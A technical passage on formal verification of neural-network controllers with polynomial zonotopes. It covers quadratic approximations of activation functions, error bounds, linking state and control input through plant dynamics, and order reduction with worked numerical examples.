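For a ReLU neuron with l < 0 < u, Kochdumper and colleagues give a closed formula. They require that g be zero at l, that it also be flat there, and that it equal u at u. A quadratic polynomial that is zero and flat at l must be a multiple of (x − l)², and the third condition fixes the multiple:

g(x) = u(x − l)² / (u − l)².

The error follows by checking ReLU on each side of zero. To the left, ReLU is 0 and the difference is −g(x), which falls from 0 at l to −ul²/(u − l)² at zero. To the right, the difference is x − g(x), which starts from that same value and ends at 0. If u is larger than |l|, it rises above zero on the way and reaches its maximum, (u + l)²/(4u), at x = (u² + l²)/(2u). The total width of the error band is therefore

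ul²/(u − l)² + (u + l)²/(4u) if u ≥ |l|,

and only the first term if u < |l|.

For comparison, ordinary zonotopes approximate ReLU on the interval [l, u] with a line of slope λ = u/(u − l). The difference between ReLU and λx is 0 at x = 0 and −ul/(u − l) at both ends of the interval, so ReLU lies in the band between λx and λx − ul/(u − l). *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same band, and *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) gives the same maximum error for a closely related relaxation.

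Kochdumper and colleagues place the line in the middle of the band, so the error should range from the negative value ul/(2(u − l)) to the positive value −ul/(2(u − l)). Their paper lists the positive value as the lower bound and the negative value as the upper bound, and reverses the bounds for sigmoid and tanh as well. Anyone implementing the formulas needs to swap the bounds.

A third option is polynomial regression. The program picks evenly spaced points in [l, u] (ten in the experiments of Kochdumper and colleagues) and fits a quadratic polynomial to the activation function at those points by least squares. The table compares the widths of the three error bands. The regression column assumes that the ten points include both ends of the interval.

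| Input interval | Closed form: error range | Closed form: width | Regression: width | Straight line: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | [−0.25, 0] | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| [−1, 3] | [−0.19, 0.33] | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| [−1, 9] | [−0.09, 1.78] | 1.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The closed form's band is half as wide as the linear one on the symmetric interval, but twice as wide on [−1, 9]. ReLU is nearly a straight line on [−1, 9], and the parabola falls below it. At x = 4.56, for example, g(x) is only 2.78. Scaling an interval scales both bands by the same factor, so which band is narrower depends only on the ratio of u to |l|. The closed form's band is wider once u exceeds about 4.4 times |l|.

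Kochdumper and colleagues warn that the closed form is less accurate whenever one bound is much larger than the other, but the formulas show that the effect depends on which bound is larger. If |l| is larger, the closed form's band is always narrower than the linear one, and the ratio of their widths is |l|/(u + |l|). The gain is small when |l| is much larger than u. On [−9, 1], for example, the closed form's band has width 0.81 and the linear one 0.90.

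Kochdumper and colleagues report that for ReLU the closed form usually gave the tighter enclosure of the network's output, even though regression gives the narrowest band in all three cases. One likely reason is that a polynomial with a narrow band can be strongly curved. On [−1, 1] the coefficient of x² is 0.25 in the closed form and 0.43 in the regression polynomial. When the program later bounds the set by adding absolute values, it treats x and x² as unrelated, so a larger coefficient widens the bounds more. For an input that fills [−1, 1], the quick bounds on the neuron's output are [−0.5, 1] with the closed form and [−0.5, 1.07] with regression.

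This also casts some doubt on another suggestion in the same paper, to run several methods in parallel and keep the one with the smallest error. That rule would pick regression in every case in the table. The band width measures the error that one neuron adds, but the program has to produce a tight set at the end of the network.

*BERN-NN-IBF* (Fatnassi, Feeney and colleagues) uses a different scheme, with separate polynomials for the lower and upper bounds of each neuron. The lower bound is chosen to be the quadratic polynomial with the smallest area between itself and ReLU over the input interval [l, u]. Restricting the search to a simple set of conditions leaves three candidates: 0, x, and x(x − l)/(u − l). The area is smallest for the straight line x if u is more than twice |l|, for the straight line 0 if |l| is more than twice u, and for the curved candidate in between.

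Separate upper and lower bounds can also follow ReLU more closely than one polynomial with a band of constant width. But a polynomial zonotope has only one polynomial per coordinate, so it cannot directly store these two bounds or the triangle relaxation that star sets use.

### Sigmoid and tanh

Smooth activation functions offer a further choice, the Taylor expansion. It takes the value, slope and curvature of μ at the midpoint m of [l, u]:

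g(x) = μ(m) + μ′(m)(x − m) + 0.5μ″(m)(x − m)².

For tanh, μ′ = 1 − tanh² and μ″ = −2 tanh · (1 − tanh²). For the sigmoid σ, μ′ = σ(1 − σ) and μ″ = σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ). The expansion is very accurate near m but does not account for the function's behavior at the ends of the interval.

The linear fallback uses the smaller of the slopes at the two ends, λ = min(μ′(l), μ′(u)). Sigmoid and tanh are steepest at zero and flatten out on both sides, so their slope on [l, u] is never less than λ. The difference μ(x) − λx therefore never decreases, and its smallest and largest values are at l and u. Placing the line halfway between them leaves an error of plus or minus

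0.5(μ(u) − μ(l) − λ(u − l)).

*From Points to Sets* (2026) uses a different line for tanh, one with the same slope as the chord joining the ends of the curve. The table gives the widths of the tanh error bands on two intervals, again with ten points for the regression.

| Approximation of tanh | Width on [−1, 1] | Width on [0, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Line with the smaller end slope | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Line with the slope of the chord | 0.16 | 0.28 |
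| Taylor expansion, degree 2 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Quadratic regression | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The quadratic polynomials are clearly better than the lines on [0, 2], where tanh bends in one direction, but not on [−1, 1]. Tanh is antisymmetric about zero, so the best-fitting quadratic polynomial on [−1, 1] has no x² term and is just a line. The second-order Taylor expansion is g(x) = x, which is worse than the chord. A neuron whose input is centred on zero therefore needs a polynomial of at least degree 3 to improve on a line.

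Regression is the most accurate in both columns. It also usually did better than the Taylor expansion for sigmoid and tanh in the experiments of Kochdumper and colleagues.

The line with the smaller end slope gives exact bounds on the neuron's output, although it looks poor in the table. The lowest value in its band is μ(l) and the highest is μ(u). On [−1, 1] its bounds are ±0.76, whereas the line with the chord's slope gives ±0.84.

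CORA users can choose between such methods with the poly_method setting. The manual by Althoff and colleagues shows it in an example that trains a network.

### Bounding the error

The enclosure is valid only if the error bound holds everywhere in [l, u], not just at the points used for fitting. For ReLU, the program can find the bound exactly. Let g(x) = rx² + sx + t be the fitted polynomial. The difference ReLU(x) − g(x) is −rx² − sx − t on [l, 0] and −rx² + (1 − s)x − t on [0, u]. Each piece is quadratic, so its extreme values lie at the ends of its interval or at its vertex, which is at x = −s/(2r) for the first piece and x = (1 − s)/(2r) for the second. The program evaluates the difference at l, 0, u and any vertex that lies inside its interval, at most five points in all, and takes the smallest and largest values as the error bounds.

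For sigmoid and tanh there is no such short list of points, so Kochdumper and colleagues combine sampling with a bound on the slope. The slope of μ lies between 0 and a known maximum M, which is 0.25 for sigmoid and 1 for tanh. The slope of g is a linear function of x, so its smallest value g′min and largest value g′max are at the ends of the interval. The slope of the difference μ − g therefore lies between −g′max and M − g′min, and its absolute value is at most

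L = max(|g′max|, |M − g′min|).

If the samples are δ/L apart, the difference can change by at most δ between neighbouring samples. The program therefore uses the largest sampled value plus δ as the upper bound and the smallest minus δ as the lower bound. Both bounds are valid and lie within δ of the true maximum and minimum. The experiments used δ = 0.001.

The paper prints g′max instead of g′min in the second term of L. This looks like a misprint, since the correct range for the slope appears just before it. For the regression polynomial for tanh on [0, 2], the slope ranges from about −0.09 to 1.03. The correct L is therefore 1.09, for which the rule takes about 2,200 samples, while the printed formula gives 1.03. The bound would still hold with the smaller value, because every point is within half a spacing of some sample, so the rule uses twice as many samples as it needs. That margin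 might not be enough for a polynomial whose slope is strongly negative somewhere in the interval.

Ladner and Althoff simplify the last step by adding an error of plus or minus a single number, the largest absolute difference plus δ. This widens the error range only a little when the error is spread evenly around zero, but a lot when it is one-sided. The closed form for ReLU on [−1, 1] has the error range [−0.25, 0], which would become [−0.25, 0.25], as wide as the linear band. With regression, which Ladner and Althoff use, the width of the error range on the same interval grows from 0.15 to 0.21.

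### Dependent or independent error

Each approximated neuron adds one generator for its error, and the program must treat that generator's factor as either dependent or independent. An ordinary zonotope also gains a generator for each ReLU neuron whose input interval contains zero, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes, but its factors are all of the same kind.

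Kochdumper and colleagues represent the approximation error with an independent factor. The next affine map keeps this factor, and all neurons of the next layer share it, so the map loses no precision. Precision is lost when the next polynomial is applied, because the program then has to enclose the products that contain independent factors.

Suppose the error b passes through two layers that each square their input. The exact result, b⁴, lies in [0, 1]. If b is independent, the first square becomes 0.5 + 0.5b′. Squaring that gives 0.25 + 0.5b′ + 0.25b′². Replacing b′² with 0.5 + 0.5b″ then gives 0.375 + 0.5b′ + 0.125b″, which has the range [−0.25, 1]. If b is dependent, the program stores b⁴ exactly, and even the quick bounding method returns [0, 1] because the exponent is even. The error of one neuron is usually small compared with the set, but in a deep network the errors of the early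 layers pass through many such steps.

Ladner and Althoff add the error as a dependent generator and use no independent generators in the network. *Exponent Relaxation of Polynomial Zonotopes and Its Applications in Formal Neural Network Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2024) also adds the error through new dependent factors. With these factors, evaluating a polynomial on the set is exact, and the only remaining sources of over-approximation in a layer are the error bands and order reduction.

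This exactness matters for a theorem in their 2023 paper. For a single layer, the enclosure converges to the exact output set as the polynomial degree grows and δ shrinks, provided there is no order reduction. They illustrate this with a random sigmoid layer and degrees from 1 to 5. At degree 5, the enclosure even follows a gap in the side of the output set. Convergence is much slower for ReLU because of its corner. The best possible error of a polynomial approximation falls only in proportion to 1/degree for ReLU, but exponentially for sigmoid and tanh.

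Representing errors as dependent factors makes the polynomial zonotope's representation larger. The quadrotor's controller has 192 hidden neurons, so one pass through it can add 192 dependent factors, and the proof needs 50 passes. Keeping them all is impractical, so order reduction has to convert many of them into independent factors.

Using lines instead of quadratic polynomials in some layers also reduces the number of generators, since a line adds only its error term. Ladner and Althoff show that the neuron with the highest degree determines the number of generators for the whole layer, so once one neuron uses a quadratic polynomial, the others can too without adding generators. Kochdumper and colleagues left open how to decide which layers should be linear. Ladner and Althoff's program raises the degree automatically where the estimated benefit is greatest.

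### Evidence from single networks

The first tests of the method used networks alone, without a plant. The experiment mentioned earlier used three random 50-neuron networks, one each for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, all with a single hidden layer. In all three plots, the polynomial zonotope fits the exact output set more closely than the ordinary zonotope does. It also fits more closely than the star set for ReLU and the Taylor model for sigmoid and tanh. The paper gives no areas or computation times for this test, and a single hidden layer is the easiest case because there are no later layers in which errors can grow.

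The second test used ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. The program used quadratic regression in the first two layers and straight lines in the rest, and it split the input set until it could decide each case. Kochdumper and colleagues ran it on the same type of machine as VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers, and compared its times with those of 13 tools from the 2021 and 2022 editions.

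The paper reports times for five combinations of network and specification. Polynomial zonotopes took between 0.16 s and 0.43 s and were the fastest on one combination, with 0.31 s against 0.37 s for the next tool. On the other four, nnenum was between two and about six times as fast. The paper concludes only that the method is about as fast as the best tool on some problems. It is also hard to tell from the times how much the curved sets contributed, because the program split the input set and used lines in four of the six layers.

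Both tests are now mainly of historical interest. ACAS Xu has become a standard exercise, and MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, uses it in its documentation as an example for α,β-CROWN, a verifier that does not use polynomial zonotopes. CORA's developers have also kept changing its network verification, which the 2026 manual describes as significantly improved.

Kern and Sinz apply the idea outside the original program, storing polynomial bounds for ReLU networks as sparse polynomial zonotopes. On image classifiers attacked with adversarial patches (small image regions that an attacker may change), they proved more cases and got tighter bounds than other methods that propagate bounds through a network.

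*Formally Verifying Analog Neural Networks Under Process Variations Using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Abu-Haeyeh, Ladner et al., 2026) applies the layer algorithm to networks built as analog circuits, in which small manufacturing differences change the weights. Each weight is modeled as a polynomial in two properties of the transistors, plus a small remainder, so the weights form a polynomial zonotope too. The same three factors appear in every layer, so the analysis accounts for how all weights on a chip vary together. For a small convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, the analysis took 3.4 s per input, compared with more than 23 hours for 1,000 circuit simulations, and the enclosure contained 99.5% of the simulated outputs. It missed the rest because the assumed range of the transistor properties covers only about 99% of chips.

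## How is the link between state and control input kept through the plant?

When a set of states passes through the network, the output set keeps the dependent factors of the state set. Each choice of values for these factors therefore gives a state and, up to a small error, the controller's command in that state. The plant dynamics must be applied to these pairs. If a program separates them, the enclosure grows quickly, as the toy loop in the first section showed.

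Kochdumper and colleagues keep the pairs together by making the control input part of the state for the length of one control cycle.

### One control cycle

In each cycle, their program takes four steps:

1. It passes the current set of states through the network and obtains the set of control inputs.
2. It combines the two sets into one set of pairs (x, u), in which state and input share their factors.
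3. It computes where these pairs can go during the cycle under the extended system dx/dt = f(x, u, w), du/dt = 0.
4. It drops u and keeps x as the starting set for the next cycle.

For the quadrotor, the extended system has 15 variables: 12 for the state and three for the control inputs.

The equation du/dt = 0 keeps the command constant during the cycle, as a digital controller does. Its main purpose is to make u a state variable. Reachability programs can also handle uncertain inputs, but they let such an input take any value in its set at any moment, regardless of the state. Treating u as an uncertain input would therefore lose its link with the state and let the command change during a cycle. This treatment does suit the disturbance w, which remains an uncertain input.

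Step 3 produces a set for the end of the cycle and sets for the time intervals within it. The program uses the interval sets to check safety, because the plant can enter an unsafe state between two evaluations of the network. Only the set for the end of the cycle is carried into the next cycle. Althoff notes that the interval sets add little to the growth of later sets, so the program can compute them less tightly.

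### Joining the sets in matrices

Step 2 is meant to pair each state only with the control input computed for it. Although the step is called a Cartesian product, a true Cartesian product would pair every state with every control input.

The small ReLU network from the previous section makes a convenient example. Suppose it controls a plant with one state variable, x = a. The program enclosed the network's output in u = 0.125 − 0.5a + 0.25a² + 0.125b. With shared factors, the set of pairs has the centre (0, 0.125) and the matrices

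```
G = |  1     0    |     GI = | 0     |     E = | 1  2 |
    | -0.5   0.25 |          | 0.125 |
```

The upper rows of G and GI correspond to the state x, and the lower rows to the control input u. The first column of G is the generator (1, −0.5), which is multiplied by a, so when a rises, the state rises and the control input falls.

The general Cartesian product of Kochdumper and Althoff gives all factors new identifiers and arranges the generators in blocks:

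```
G = | 1   0     0    |     GI = | 0     |     E = | 1  0  0 |
    | 0  -0.5   0.25 |          | 0.125 |         | 0  1  2 |
```

The exponent matrix now has two rows, so the state depends on a₁ and the command on a₂. This is correct for two unrelated sets, but for a state and its command it produces a full rectangle of pairs. The rectangle includes x = 1, u = 1, although the enclosure contains only commands between −0.25 and 0 when x = 1. Its area is 2.5, compared with 0.5 for the set with shared factors.

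In general, let the state have the dependent generators G₁ and the exponents E₁. The version with shared factors is then

```
G = | G1   0  |     GI = | GI1   0   |     E = | E1  E2 |
    | G2   G2'|          | GI2   GI2'|
```

where G2′ and GI2′ hold the generators that arose inside the network. The layer algorithm delivers the columns in this arrangement. When it applies a quadratic polynomial, it rescales the existing generators and appends the new products behind them, so the old exponents E₁ stay in front.

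The same holds for the independent generators. If the state contains a term 0.1b and the network responds to it with −0.05b, the two coefficients form one column, (0.1, −0.05). The product thus preserves the linear part of a link through independent factors, which exact addition does not. But independent factors have no identifiers, so a program can match them only by their position. If it reduces the order of the set inside the network, some columns may no longer correspond. The program has to treat those as unrelated, because pairing the wrong columns would be as dangerous as giving two unrelated factors the same identifier.

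### Ten cycles with and without the link

The toy loop from the first section has the plant dx/dt = u, the controller u = −x and a control cycle of 0.5 s, so the next state is x + 0.5u. The state starts in the interval [−1, 1].

With the link, the set of pairs of state and control input u is (1, −1)a. The extended system multiplies it by the matrix with rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), which gives (0.5, −1)a. Dropping u leaves 0.5a, an interval of radius 0.5. Without the link, the set of pairs is (1, 0)a₁ + (0, −1)a₂, and the same matrix turns it into (1, 0)a₁ + (−0.5, −1)a₂. Dropping u then leaves a₁ − 0.5a₂, an interval of radius 1.5.

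Each further cycle multiplies the radius by the same factor. The radii are 0.25 and 2.25 after two cycles, 0.03 and 7.6 after five, and 0.001 and 58 after ten, which are the values given in the first section.

No set in this example is curved. The pairs (1, −1)a form a line segment, which an ordinary zonotope represents exactly. A program based on zonotopes would therefore get the same small radii, as long as it stored state and input as two rows of the same generators. The problem in some tools is the conversion between network and plant that Schilling and colleagues criticise.

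### Conservative polynomialization

For most plants, the extended system is nonlinear and has no exact solution formula. Kochdumper and colleagues could have used any reachability algorithm for nonlinear systems, but they chose Althoff's conservative polynomialization because it works especially well with polynomial zonotopes.

Polynomialization extends the linear approximation of earlier programs, which treat the approximation error as an uncertain input, as in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization* by Althoff, Stursberg and Buss (2008). It also keeps the quadratic terms, so only the remaining error becomes an uncertain input.

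The program divides the control cycle into short time steps of length h. Here z denotes the pair (x, u), and F denotes the right-hand side of the extended system. In each time step, the program does the following.

**Expansion.** It chooses a point z* and expands F around it:

F(z) = F(z*) + A(z − z*) + Q(z − z*) + L.

Here A is the matrix of first derivatives, Q collects the quadratic terms, and L is the error of the approximation. The Lagrange remainder expresses L through the third derivatives of F, and interval arithmetic uses this formula to bound L with a box. Althoff places z* roughly where the centre of the set will be after half a time step.

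**Main part.** The program holds the quadratic terms at the value they have at the start of the time step. What is left is a linear equation with a constant input, whose solution after time h is

e^(Ah) z + Γ · (F(z*) − Az* + Q(z − z*)), with Γ = ∫₀ʰ e^(As) ds.

The term e^(Ah) z is a linear map of the current set, and Q(z − z*) is a quadratic map of the same set. Both contain the same dependent factors, and the program combines them by exact addition.

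The remainder consists of the change in the quadratic terms during the time step, the error L, and the disturbance. The program encloses their joint effect in a zonotope and adds it with new independent factors.

Bounding the remainder L requires the set of states the plant can reach during the time step, but that set depends on L. Kochdumper and Althoff start with the error set from the previous time step, enlarge it a little and compute the states the plant could reach if the errors stayed within it. Then they compute the errors that can occur at those states. If these errors lie inside the assumed set, the assumption holds, because a trajectory could leave the computed states only after its error had exceeded the assumed bound. Otherwise the program enlarges the set and repeats the computation. On their four test systems, this took one to three rounds.

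Kochdumper and Althoff illustrate the main part with the plant dx/dt = −x + x², the starting set [−1, 1] and a single time step of length 1. Expanding at zero gives A = −1 and Q = x², while L vanishes because the equation has no cubic terms. With x = a, the main part is

0.368a + 0.632a²,

which ranges over [−0.054, 1]. An ordinary zonotope has to replace a² with 0.5 + 0.5b, where b is a new factor, and gets [−0.368, 1].

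The range [−0.054, 1], which they call exact, is exact only for the main part. The reachable set is [−0.225, 1], according to the equation's solution formula. A trajectory that starts at −1 ends at −0.225, but the main part puts it at 0.264 because it holds x² at its starting value of 1, while the true x² shrinks. The remainder has to cover this gap of 0.49. At the same starting point, the gap is 0.017 for a time step of 0.1 and 0.0002 for a time step of 0.01. A step ten times shorter thus makes the gap almost a hundred times smaller, which more than makes up for the larger number of steps.

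Shorter time steps do not reduce the effect of L in the same way, because its contribution in each step is roughly proportional to the step's length. Ten short steps therefore add about as much as one step ten times as long. L depends mainly on the size of the set. With quadratic terms included, halving the set's width makes L about eight times smaller, whereas with a linear approximation the corresponding error becomes only four times smaller. If L is the main source of error, a user can split the set or expand the equations to a higher degree.

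Althoff tested how much the quadratic terms and the curved sets each contribute, using a biological model of ageing with nine state variables and no controller. All three variants in the table could split the set when the approximation error became too large.

| Approximation of the plant | Set representation | Sets in parallel at the end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Ordinary zonotopes | 98 | 18,316 s |
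| Quadratic | Ordinary zonotopes | 6 | 4,121 s |
| Quadratic | Polynomial zonotopes | 1 | 1,180 s |

The quadratic approximation accounts for most of the saving in this test. Polynomial zonotopes made the last splits unnecessary, and the variant that used them gave the tightest enclosure. That variant spent 1,121 of its 1,180 s bounding L with a slow interval arithmetic package, so the run times are a poor measure of how long the set operations take.

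### When the network cancels a curve in the plant

Curved sets matter for keeping the link between state and input when the controller responds to a nonlinear effect of the plant. Suppose the next state is x + 0.5x² + u and the controller is u = −0.5x². The controller cancels the plant's quadratic term exactly, so every state stays where it is, and the true set after one cycle is still [−1, 1] if the initial set is [−1, 1].

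With polynomial zonotopes, the state is a and the input is −0.5a². The plant's own quadratic term is 0.5a², and exact addition gives

a + 0.5a² − 0.5a² = a.

The two quadratic terms have the same exponent, so they merge and disappear. The result is exact and stays exact in every later cycle.

An ordinary zonotope cannot store a². The analysis of the network encloses −0.5a² in −0.25 − 0.25b₁, and the analysis of the plant encloses 0.5a² in 0.25 + 0.25b₂. The sum is

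a − 0.25b₁ + 0.25b₂,

with the range [−1.5, 1.5]. The link through a is still there, but the quadratic terms have lost theirs. One could repair this example by hand by using the same factor for both squares. That would require the program to recognise that the network and the plant produced the same curve, and keeping the exponents is a systematic way of doing so.

The excess grows quickly with each cycle. If the zonotope has radius r, the two enclosures together add 0.5r². A radius of 1 therefore grows to 1.5, 2.6, 6.1 and 24 over the first four cycles, and is above 300 after the fifth.

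In practice the cancellation is never complete, because the polynomials that approximate the neurons can cancel against the plant's quadratic terms, but the intervals that bound their approximation errors cannot.

### What weakens the link over many cycles

In their work on subsets of reachable sets, Kochdumper and colleagues proved that the plant algorithm preserves the link to the starting state, meaning that substituting a starting state's factor values into the final set gives an enclosure of everything the plant can reach from that state. They proved this property for each set operation and then showed that it still holds when operations are applied in sequence. The remainders don't break this link because they contain no dependent factors and are simply added to the result of the substitution.

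This link was preserved well enough to be useful in a test on a 12-dimensional quadrotor that had no neural network. Once the reachable set was available, the program took 0.13 s to find a starting state from which the quadrotor broke an altitude limit during a 5 s flight. Searching with repeated simulations took 10.4 s on average.

The theorem does not say how large the set for a single starting state will be, and it can be large. In the same paper, a Van der Pol oscillator starts with x₁ between −1.2 and −0.8 and x₂ between 0.8 and 1.2. After 1 s, the enclosure for x₂ is

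2.52 − 0.1a₁ + 0.2a₂ − 0.09a₁² − 0.1a₁a₂ + 0.27b.

The starting state (−0.9, 1.08) corresponds to a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 0.4. Substituting these values leaves an interval from 2.24 to 2.78, even though the oscillator has no disturbance and so can reach only one value from that state. Over the whole starting set, the terms in a₁ and a₂ vary by about 0.30 in either direction. After only one second, the remainder is almost as large, at 0.27.

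In a closed loop, each approximated neuron adds an independent error term in every cycle, and each time step of the plant adds an independent remainder. Disturbances also add independent terms, but these represent real uncertainty and have no link to preserve, since a gust of wind in one time step need not be related to the wind in the next. Order reduction also turns dependent generators into independent ones.

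The harm from these terms depends on whether later cycles treat them linearly. The table gives the radius of the state set for the linear toy loop when the enclosure of the network adds an error of up to 0.1 in either direction to the input in each cycle. In the first case, the program links the new errors to the controller's later responses, as the product with shared factors does. In the second, it links only the original factor a.

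| Cycle | Errors linked | Errors not linked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 1.62 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 5.67 |

When the program links the errors, the controller halves each old error in every cycle, and the radius settles at 0.1. Without those links, the set eventually grows without limit, even though the link to the starting state remains intact. The growth starts only after three cycles of shrinking, so a user who looked only at the first few cycles would miss it.

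Independent factors lose the link between state and control input in nonlinear terms. In the earlier loop, where the controller cancels the plant's quadratic term, if previous errors have made a tenth of the set independent, then x = 0.9a + 0.1b. The terms in a² still cancel, but those in ab and b² do not, because the network and the plant each enclose them with new factors. The radius grows from 1 to 1.19 in the first cycle. All of the added width is independent, so more terms fail to cancel in the second cycle, and the radius reaches 1.77. Ordinary zonotopes would give a radius of 2.6 by then, so the polynomial form is still tighter, but by less than two cycles' worth of growth.

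This loop is an unfavourable case because its controller does not pull trajectories together. A controller that does can keep the independent part small, as in the table, if it shrinks old errors faster than the nonlinear terms enlarge them. If the independent part still grows too large, Kochdumper and Althoff's program encloses it in a few new dependent generators, an operation they call restructuring. Later nonlinear terms can then cancel again, but the new factors are not connected to the starting state.

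## How does order reduction work, and what does it cost?

Nearly every nonlinear operation and every new error term adds generators to a polynomial zonotope. Order reduction replaces many short generators with a few independent ones that enclose them. This saves memory and computing time, but it enlarges the set and removes dependencies between its coordinates. In a control loop, losing these dependencies can do more harm than enlarging the set.

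### How fast the generators multiply

A quadratic polynomial can turn h dependent generators into h(h + 3)/2, because every pair of terms adds a generator. Ten generators therefore become 65 after one quadratic layer, 2,210 after two and about 2.4 million after three. Many of these generators have the same monomial. Merging those that match leaves at most one generator for each monomial that ten factors can form, up to total degree 2 after the first layer, 4 after the second and 8 after the third.

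Each neuron in a network also adds an approximation error. The last column of the table gives the largest possible number of generators after merging, assuming layers of 50 neurons whose errors all become new dependent factors, as in the 2023 method of Ladner and Althoff.

| Quadratic layers | One generator per pair | Equal monomials merged | Merged, with 50 new errors per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
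| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 65 | 65 | 115 |
| 2 | 2,210 | 1,000 | 5,625 |
| 3 | 2,445,365 | 43,757 | 3,751,982 |

With the errors included, the exponent matrix after three layers has 160 rows and about 600 million entries. This is its size for one of the quadrotor's 50 passes through the network, before the plant adds any generators.

### The reduction of Kochdumper and Althoff

The standard method for polynomial zonotopes comes from Kochdumper and Althoff, who built it on existing methods for ordinary zonotopes. It has five steps:

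1. The program ranks all generators, dependent and independent, by their Euclidean length.
2. It keeps the longest ones unchanged, together with their monomials.
3. It encloses the others in a zonotope, which gives each monomial a factor of its own.
4. It shrinks this zonotope to n generators, where n is the dimension. The simplest way is a box with one generator along each axis, whose length is the sum of the absolute values in that coordinate.
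5. It stores the n new generators as independent generators and adds the zonotope's centre to the rest of the set.

Afterwards it deletes the rows of the exponent matrix that belong to factors that no longer occur.

To decide how many generators to replace, Kochdumper and Althoff count the centre as one of the h dependent generators. With q independent generators and an order limit ρ, the program selects the

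a = h + q − n(ρ − 1) + 1

shortest ones, rounded up and restricted to the range from 0 to h + q. At most n(ρ − 1) − 1 of the old generators remain. Together with the n sides of the box and the new centre, that makes at most nρ. If nothing old remains, the set still has n + 1 columns, which is why ρ cannot be smaller than 1 + 1/n. Without the centre in the count, the smallest possible order is 1.

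For example, the quadrotor's extended system has 15 variables, so an order limit of 50 allows 750 columns. The reduction uses 16 of them for the box and the centre, and the other 734 for old generators. If all 749 generators of such a set were dependent, the next quadratic map could turn them into 281,624 generators. The next reduction would then have to put all but 734 of those into the box.

A program needs to check that a set exceeds the limit before applying the formula. For a set exactly at the limit, the formula gives a = n + 1, so the program would enclose generators without making the set any smaller.

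The result is a valid enclosure because no step removes a point. The selected terms may share factors with the terms that stay. Giving the selected terms their own factors keeps all the old combinations of values and allows some new ones. Reducing the number of generators in the zonotope also only adds points.

### What the reduction costs on a small set

The example set from the section on the representation shows where the new points come from:

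x₁ = 4 + 2a₁ + a₂ + 2a₁³a₂ + b₁
x₂ = 4 + 2a₂ + 2a₁³a₂.

Its two shortest generators are (1, 0), which belongs to b₁, and (2, 0), which belongs to a₁. Both are horizontal, so the box around them has a single generator, (3, 0), and a new independent factor b₂:

x₁ = 4 + a₂ + 2a₁³a₂ + 3b₂
x₂ = 4 + 2a₂ + 2a₁³a₂.

The reduction widens the range of x₁ from [0, 10] to [−2, 10]. In the original set, when a₁ = 1 and a₂ = −1, the cubic term lowers x₁ by 2 but the term 2a₁ raises it by 2. After the reduction, a₁ still appears in the cubic term, but b₂ can be −1 regardless of a₁.

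Bounds computed by adding up absolute values do not show this loss, because they were already [−2, 10] for x₁ before the reduction. Boxing never changes these quick bounds. The loss appears in later operations that combine or multiply the coordinates.

Suppose the program also boxes the next-shortest generator, (1, 2). The box now has the generators (4, 0) and (0, 2), and the quick bounds on x₁ and x₂ do not change. But if a neuron in the next layer receives x₁ − x₂, the reduced set gives an input range of [−6, 6], while the true range is [−4, 4].

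The set is also no longer curved, although the program kept the cubic generator (2, 2). That generator's monomial, a₁³a₂, is now the only term containing a₁ or a₂, so it can take any value between −1 and 1 independently of the other terms. This makes the set an ordinary zonotope. A monomial makes a set curved only in combination with other terms that share its factors, and ranking generators by length does not account for this.

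A generator's length also depends on the units. For a quadrotor, a generator for 0.01 radians of uncertainty in the tilt is much shorter than one for 0.4 m of uncertainty in the position. But in hover, that tilt produces a sideways acceleration of about 0.1 m/s², which would add more than a metre of drift in 5 s if the controller didn't correct it. One remedy would be to rescale the coordinates before ranking the generators.

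### How a reduction can make the set explode

Order reduction can cause set explosion by weakening the link between state and control input. In the toy loop used earlier, the next state is x + 0.5u and the controller is u = −x, so the true interval halves in every cycle. Now suppose that a reduction inside the network cuts the link for a share s of the control input. If the state is a, the program computes

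u = −(1 − s)a − sb,

and the next state is 0.5(1 + s)a − 0.5sb. Its radius is 0.5 + s.

If the same share s is lost in every cycle, the set shrinks when s is below one half and grows when s is above it. With s = 0.4, a starting radius of 1 falls to 0.005 after 50 cycles. With s = 0.6, it rises to 117. The controller and the plant are the same in both cases, so lowering the order limit a little to save time may make the set grow until a proof that would have succeeded fails.

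Order reduction in the plant analysis poses less risk to linear links between state and input, because an independent generator can still represent an input that falls as the state rises. Boxing loses this link, however, because each generator of the box changes only one coordinate. For example, it replaces (1, −0.5), where the first coordinate is the state and the second is the input, with (1, 0) and (0, 0.5).

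### Turning independent generators back into dependent ones

Restructuring keeps the independent part from growing too large. It first cuts that part to n generators, as in step 4 of the reduction, which enlarges the set. It then gives each of these generators a new dependent factor with exponent 1, which renames factors without changing the set.

Restructuring helps in the loop from the previous section where the controller cancels the plant's quadratic term. The state began as 0.9a + 0.1b, and its radius grew from 1 to 1.19 in the first cycle and to 1.77 in the second. If the program restructures after the first cycle, the state becomes 0.9a + 0.285a₂. All squares and products then cancel, and the radius stays at 1.19 in this idealised loop.

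Even without new dependent factors, merging the independent terms slightly lowers the radius after the second cycle, from 1.77 to 1.74, because the square of a single factor lies between 0 and 1, whereas a product of two different factors can also be negative. Merging loses no accuracy in one dimension, so the smaller representation is also the more accurate one here.

The program restructures when the independent part has become too large relative to the dependent part. To measure this, it puts an upright box around each part and compares the volumes:

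volume of the box around the independent part / volume of the box around the dependent part > μ.

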